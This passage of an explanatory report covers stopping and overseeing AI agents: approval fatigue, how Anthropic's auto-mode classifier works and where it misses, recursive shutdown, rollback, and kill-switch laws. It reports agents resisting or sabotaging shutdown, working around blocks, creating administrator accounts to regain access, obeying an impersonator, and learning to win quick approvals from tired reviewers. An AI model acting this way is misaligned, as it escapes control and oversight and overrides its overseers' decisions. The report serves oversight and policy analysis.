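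Poorly designed approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect of the command clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action.

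Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep reviewers alert:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the reviewer checks all the changes together.
- The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The employer plants known errors among the agent's outputs and gives reviewers a break or more training if they miss them.
- Reviewers take regular breaks and rotate between tasks.
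- The reviewer is someone who does not benefit from approving the work.

These measures take time, and users may dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long each reviewer takes is also a form of workplace surveillance. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents could learn to produce confident, simplified plans that tired people approve quickly.

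### How an automatic monitor works

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, a fast filter decides whether to allow the action or flag it. When in doubt, it flags.
3. If the filter flags the action, a slower check reasons about it and makes the final decision.
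4. If the check blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to make a bad decision.

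The fast filter alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. With the slower check added, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17 per cent. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions for this test, so the true share missed could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

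BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The tasks included deleting old code branches and cancelling jobs, and the instructions varied in how specific they were. Judging by BestHub's figures, about 51 of the missed actions never reached the classifier because the first-step rules let them through. This account is second-hand, and an AI model labelled the actions with some human checking. But the test suggests that a monitor that stops 89 per cent of clearly dangerous commands may do much worse when the user's wishes are unclear.

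### One million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take one million harmless actions a day, and a monitor wrongly pauses 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each pause, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts.

Anthropic's measured rates imply far more work. The following table assumes that 100 of the million actions are harmful.

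| Monitor | False alarms a day | Review time a day | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter and slower check | 4,000 | 133 hours | 17 |
| Fast filter alone | 85,000 | 2,833 hours | 7 |

Using only the fast filter would catch ten more harmful actions but take 2,700 more hours, or 270 hours for each additional action caught. At $50 an hour, each one would cost $13,500. The company might pay that to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to save a test file.

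The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action the monitor shows them. With both checks, they would see 83 real alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 49 would be real. If they refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop 11 and let the other 72 through. Asking a person about every alarm could therefore let through most of the harmful actions that the monitor catches.

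Auto mode avoids this by blocking the action without asking anyone. After a false alarm, the agent usually just tries once more, and no one has to spend two minutes reviewing the action. If only one in twenty false alarms reached a person, 4,000 false alarms would lead to 200 reviews, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes each. Cases with three blocks in a row would add to this total.

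An agent may still find another way to do what the monitor has just blocked. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but an instruction is weaker than a restriction. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on with a different approach. The user could not tell whether it still respected the boundary they had set.

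### Stopping agents that have started other agents

Some agents start other agents and delegate work to them. If someone stops only the first agent, the others may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal also sends it to every agent it started.

Suppose an agent starts three others, and each of those starts three more, for a total of 13. A person can stop them all with one command if every agent passes it on. But if one of the agents in the middle has crashed, the three below it never receive the command. It is safer for the platform that runs the agents to keep its own list and stop each one directly. Even then, the platform can stop only the agents on its list, and it may miss programs that agents left running elsewhere, as some agents did at OpenAI.

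Time limits catch some of the agents that a shutdown misses. If every agent ends after 30 minutes unless something renews it, an abandoned agent cannot run for days. A 30-minute limit saves computing costs but is far too slow to prevent a deletion. Longer tasks need renewals, and 1,000 agents would need 2,000 an hour, too many for a person to consider. Software could instead renew an agent only while the agent that started it is still running. The agent should not be able to renew itself, or the limit would have no effect.

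Reid and colleagues also recommend a cap on how many agents can run at once. The cap does not make any individual agent safer, but it limits how many agents a fault can spread to and makes it easier to find them all afterwards.

The platform could first slow the agent down, then cut off its access to one tool, and shut it down only if the problem continues. These milder first steps make false alarms less disruptive, but they give a fast agent more time to do harm.

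### Rollback and isolation

Rollback works well for files if copies exist where the agent cannot change them. Software can often save these copies automatically, but a person usually has to decide which version to restore. If an agent corrupted some records at noon and nobody noticed until five, restoring a copy from just before noon also erases the afternoon's correct entries. Grouping an agent's related steps so that a person can undo them together reduces this work.

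Before an agent acts, it helps to check whether anyone could reverse the action. For example, when an agent tries to run a command that could discard unsaved code changes, auto mode now first checks which changes the command would destroy.

Isolation means cutting an agent off from networks, data and accounts. Software can do this in seconds, but people may need days to find every password the agent copied and every machine it used. Isolation also cannot recover data the agent has already sent out. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, deleting it might not have removed every copy.

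A waiting period can keep purchases and contracts reversible. Reid and colleagues suggest a delay before a deal between agents becomes final, so that the people responsible can cancel it. A 24-hour delay gives them ample time, but only if someone checks the deals before it ends.

### How much to leave to people

Anthropic wants automatic checks to replace most real-time review. Besides its experiment, it cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed between the modes, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

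Reid and colleagues would automate low-risk, reversible decisions and keep human review for high-impact, irreversible or unusual ones. If one action in 10,000 needs review, the company in the example has 100 requests a day, few enough for two people to spend ten minutes on each. They would also be less likely to tire than reviewers who face thousands. But software has to pick out these actions, and reviewers never see the ones it wrongly treats as routine.

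The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight, including a way to stop high-risk systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's approach is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

Another option is to slow agents to a pace that people can follow. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should delay work, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to handle a request properly, or 30 requests an hour, but the agents send 90. The reviewer must either spend only 40 seconds on each or fall behind by 60 an hour. Limiting the agents to 30 requests an hour gives the reviewer the full two minutes for each.

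No company could slow all its agents' work in this way, because reviewing a million actions a day at two minutes each would take more than 4,000 people. Slowing agents also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors do not slow theirs, and it can be dangerous when the agents are defending against an attack. Delays are most useful for a few types of action, such as large payments, where waiting an hour does little harm.

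Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. This may be a better use of their attention, except when harm happens too quickly for them to stop it.

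Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also extend Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to AI agents. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which supports breaks and fewer requests but is little evidence of how years of supervision affect people.

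Reserving human approval for a few irreversible actions is probably the best use of reviewers' time. This works only if permissions, caps and monitors limit the harm from the agent's other actions, which nobody will review beforehand.

### How agents differ from markets and plants

A market halt depends on a price and a fuel tank's automatic shutoff depends on the fuel level, but harm from an AI agent may have no single measurable threshold. For example, the same upload command can be routine if it sends code to a private company archive, but cause a serious leak if it sends the code to a public website. Owners can limit money spent, files deleted or data sent out, but each limit covers only one type of harm.

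Publishing the thresholds is also riskier than in share markets. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits on resources that agents from several companies share, with triggers that the participants do not know, because an agent might otherwise learn to stay just below them. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest company to design agents that do not cause false trips.

Stopping an agent may leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original once it has copied it. If a monitor stops it after 6,000, neither database is complete, and staff may not be able to serve customers until someone finishes or reverses the move. As in a chemical plant, the designer has to define a safe state in advance. The agent could keep all the originals until it has copied and checked every record. A stop before then would leave the old database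 intact.

A stop also has to handle unanswered approval requests. If a person approves one after the agent has stopped, the software might carry out an action that no longer makes sense. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that a stop withdraw all open requests and reject later answers. The stop should also record that nobody refused the requests, because a restarted agent might otherwise treat the interruption as a refusal.

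An exchange can halt all trading on its own platform, but an agent's actions may span many firms. The agent might order goods from one company, book transport with another and send customer data to a third. The company that runs the agent can stop it at once but cannot on its own cancel the orders or delete the data. Reid and colleagues point out that the company depends on the other firms' cooperation, contracts or the courts, all of which work at human speed. Firms that share a marketplace can agree on common stops and cancellation periods. On the open internet, there may be nobody with the authority to stop all the agents involved.

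Unlike a physical process such as filling a fuel tank, an AI agent may act to avoid being stopped. It could do this without any wish to survive, because being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. Agents at OpenAI created administrator accounts and regained access they had lost. The mechanism for stopping an agent should therefore run on a system that the agent cannot change, with credentials it cannot obtain. Reid and colleagues add that monitoring agents' messages could push the agents to communicate in hidden ways if the monitor's limits conflict with their goals. They recommend that developers not use a safety monitor's scores to train the agents it monitors.

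### When the automatic stop fails

Automatic stops are software too, and can fail like the agents they are meant to control. AWS's health checks removed working equipment during an outage, and a Cloudflare kill switch caused a separate outage. A monitor for AI agents is harder to test than either, because it has to interpret instructions in ordinary language.

Plant designers answer the same objection by keeping a trip simple and separate from the control system. A spending cap fits this model well. It adds up payments and blocks the next one if it would push the total over the limit. Engineers can test it with a few payments on either side of the limit, and an agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one. If the bank enforces the cap, it still works when the company's own systems fail.

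A classifier is neither simple nor fully independent. Auto mode uses one of Anthropic's models to check another, and related models may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen when AI systems evaluate other AI systems.

Suppose a classifier misses 17 of 100 harmful actions, and a separate set of permissions and caps would let 20 of the 100 through. If their failures are independent, about three harmful actions get past both. If the permissions and caps allow every action the classifier misses, all 17 get through. A second classifier built on the same model might therefore help less than a simple cap.

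A simple limit such as a payment cap does not block a small payment to a fraudster. Owners need a classifier to catch harms that depend on an action's meaning, and simple limits to contain the damage when the classifier is wrong. They also have to test both regularly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the figure does not measure how often the classifier fails in normal use.

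Like Cloudflare with its own services, the owner also has to decide whether to block actions or let them through if the monitor stops responding. Blocking is safer for payments and deletions, although it halts all the agents that depend on the monitor. Agents that only read files could continue without the monitor, provided they cannot send what they read anywhere else.

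## What the law requires of a human stop

Unless a law requires otherwise, the owner of an AI agent decides which limits and stops to install. A complete legal rule would specify who may stop the system, on what evidence and how fast, and who may restart it. Existing rules for AI do not specify most of this.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, which develops the system, must build in this ability. The deployer, which uses the system, must make sure somebody oversees it, largely by following the provider's instructions.

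Perez points out that neither duty establishes who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what happens if the stop comes too late. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but the Act sets no conditions for restarting it.

Article 14 sets no time limit either. Suppose an agent can do serious harm within one minute, and its overseer needs five minutes to understand a warning. A button that halts the agent in a second appears to satisfy the wording, although the overseer would press it four minutes too late. The designer of a nuclear plant would have to compare the time until harm with the time the operator needs, and automate the stop if the operator would be too slow.

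The Act also does little to define a safe state, though the state a system is left in can matter as much as the stop itself. Perez gives the example of an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. Its locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. But the running locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. As the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

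The duty to provide a stop does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that in June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or works in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but lists only the Act's transparency duties for a typical coding agent. The agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds would therefore probably not have needed a stop button, whereas a recruitment agent would need one even if the employer took days to act on the ranking. Regulating systems by how much their decisions matter to people's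 safety and rights is sensible, but it does not single out the systems that are hardest to stop.

Technical standards may add detail. European standards bodies were still drafting the standard on human oversight in early 2026, and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. A standard could require providers to state how much time an overseer has and to test whether people can act within that time.

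### Shutdown laws in Korea, California and Congress

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but according to Perez, the provision operates only when a government agency requests a shutdown. The agency must first learn about the failure, so the provision can do little about harm that is over in minutes. Korea's newer general law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026, but Perez finds that it does not set up institutions to carry out a stop either.

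A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of powerful AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

On 23 July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to keep the ability to disable their own systems and obey government orders to do so. Officials would not be able to disable the systems directly. The bill covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

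The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
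- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Sabotage, concealment and loss of control can happen before anyone is hurt, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster. But the bill sets few firm deadlines for the steps that lead to a stop.

| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
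| The Secretary decides whether to issue an order | None |
| The company confirms that it has carried out the order | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Service resumes | No provision |

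The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active on its servers for about 46 hours. A company that noticed such an attack at the start could report it 13 days after it ended and still meet the deadline. The bill's duty to keep a working means of shutdown is more useful for fast failures, because the company's own staff or software could shut the system down without waiting for an order.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Anadolu therefore treats the attack as a warning that would not necessarily have triggered the proposed law. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as requiring a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs.

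Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the attack. The attack may explain when the bill was introduced, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had not enacted any law on stopping AI.

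### The order of 12 June 2026

By then, the US government had already used export controls to force a company to stop an AI service. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

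The company had 90 minutes, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. That is very fast for a government order but far too slow to stop an agent that is deleting a database. The government was concerned that people might misuse the models, a danger that could continue for as long as the models stayed available.

The government said it issued the order because someone had shown a way to bypass the safeguards, but it did not disclose a specific national security threat. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law and based on technical facts. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its legal basis.

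The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass. Users had lost the service within hours and waited 19 days to get it back.

A more selective stop would have disrupted fewer people. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. This ability would not have helped Anthropic obey an order based on nationality unless it knew its users' nationalities, but it might have let the company block only the bypass, as the new classifier later did.

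Aviation has a clearer procedure for restarting. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The agency set no date for the fleet's return, but later specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such conditions for lifting an order, so a company could ask for a reversal but would not know in advance what it had to fix.

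### Perez's four kinds of stop

Perez argues that stopping an automated system is mainly a legal and institutional practice, although the phrase "kill switch" makes it sound like an engineering problem. A switch works only if somebody has the authority to use it, knows when to use it and is willing to act.

His simplest example is an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of it, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The escalator had a stop button both times, but two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked.

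Perez compares four kinds of stop:

| Example | Who may stop it | Evidence for a stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Bystanders may fail to act, or press the button needlessly |
| Process plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | An abrupt stop can cause an accident |
| Railway | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals defined in rule books | A stopped train affects the trains around it |
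| Agentic AI | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each control a part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Nobody can stop the whole, and the system may work around a stop |

An AI agent combines the difficulties of the other three. For example, a cloud provider may be able to cut an agent off but not know that anything is wrong.

Agents may also resist being stopped. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those situations were artificial, and in another benchmark with realistic, harmless scenarios the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent. Agents may also obey the wrong person. One shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges at the request of a stranger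 who had copied the owner's display name. A law that only required companies to make their agents obey stop commands would not deal with either problem. Perez wants stops to rely on controls outside the agent, and commands to come from people whose authority the system has checked.

One survey covered 40 laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

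Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, including the cloud services it runs on. The government would have emergency power over this infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. Because stops will sometimes fail, he also wants backup channels, ways to contain and repair the damage, and fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

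The right to evidence could help regulators understand a failure sooner, and power over infrastructure would give them another way to act, but neither would let an official act fast enough to stop a deletion. Perez considers courts and agencies weakest against small harms that need an early stop and catastrophes that unfold too fast to document. His incident data also suggest that better legal authority will not be enough for agents, since the main thing missing in those incidents was the technical means to stop them.

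Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. A similar rule for AI companies would save time by letting the engineer on duty stop an agent without first finding a manager.

### Oversight that people cannot provide

Some legal scholars object that oversight duties require people to make checks they cannot perform, and then leave them with the blame. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. According to Perez's summary, Green concluded that these policies make the algorithms seem legitimate because a person checks them, even though people cannot check them effectively. Melanie Fink reads Article 14 as treating the overseer as a fail-safe who steps in when the other safeguards have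 failed. The overseer then has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do badly.

Researchers use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system they do not control. A company may have an incentive to keep someone in this position even if they cannot intervene effectively. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. If a company relied on such approvals for human oversight, most of the dangerous commands would go ahead with an employee's consent on record.

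Training and a clear duty do not always solve the problem. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of unstable landing approaches. Pilots have the means and authority to abandon these approaches, and a rule requires them to, yet they abandon only about 3 per cent of them.

The main reply is that a legal duty makes companies build a stopping mechanism they might otherwise leave out. In 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit trains with continuous brakes that the driver could control. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill from Lieu and Moran would likewise require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

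The bill also penalizes the company, not the employee at the controls. A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so one day's fine could equal about two weeks of that revenue. The fine would be a weaker threat to a company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day.

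Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Reason that such a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the government requires. This worry is reasonable, since Knight Capital had judged its own controls sufficient under the market access rule. Regulators could have found the gap by asking Knight to show that its controls would stop a runaway program.

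A law could require every company to build a working stop, but accept a person as the safeguard only if tests showed that ordinary staff could respond in time. Otherwise the company would have to automate the stop or slow the system down. The tests would also give overseers some protection, because a company could hardly blame an employee for missing a deadline that its own tests had shown nobody could meet. Neither Article 14 nor the AI Kill Switch Act explicitly requires such tests.
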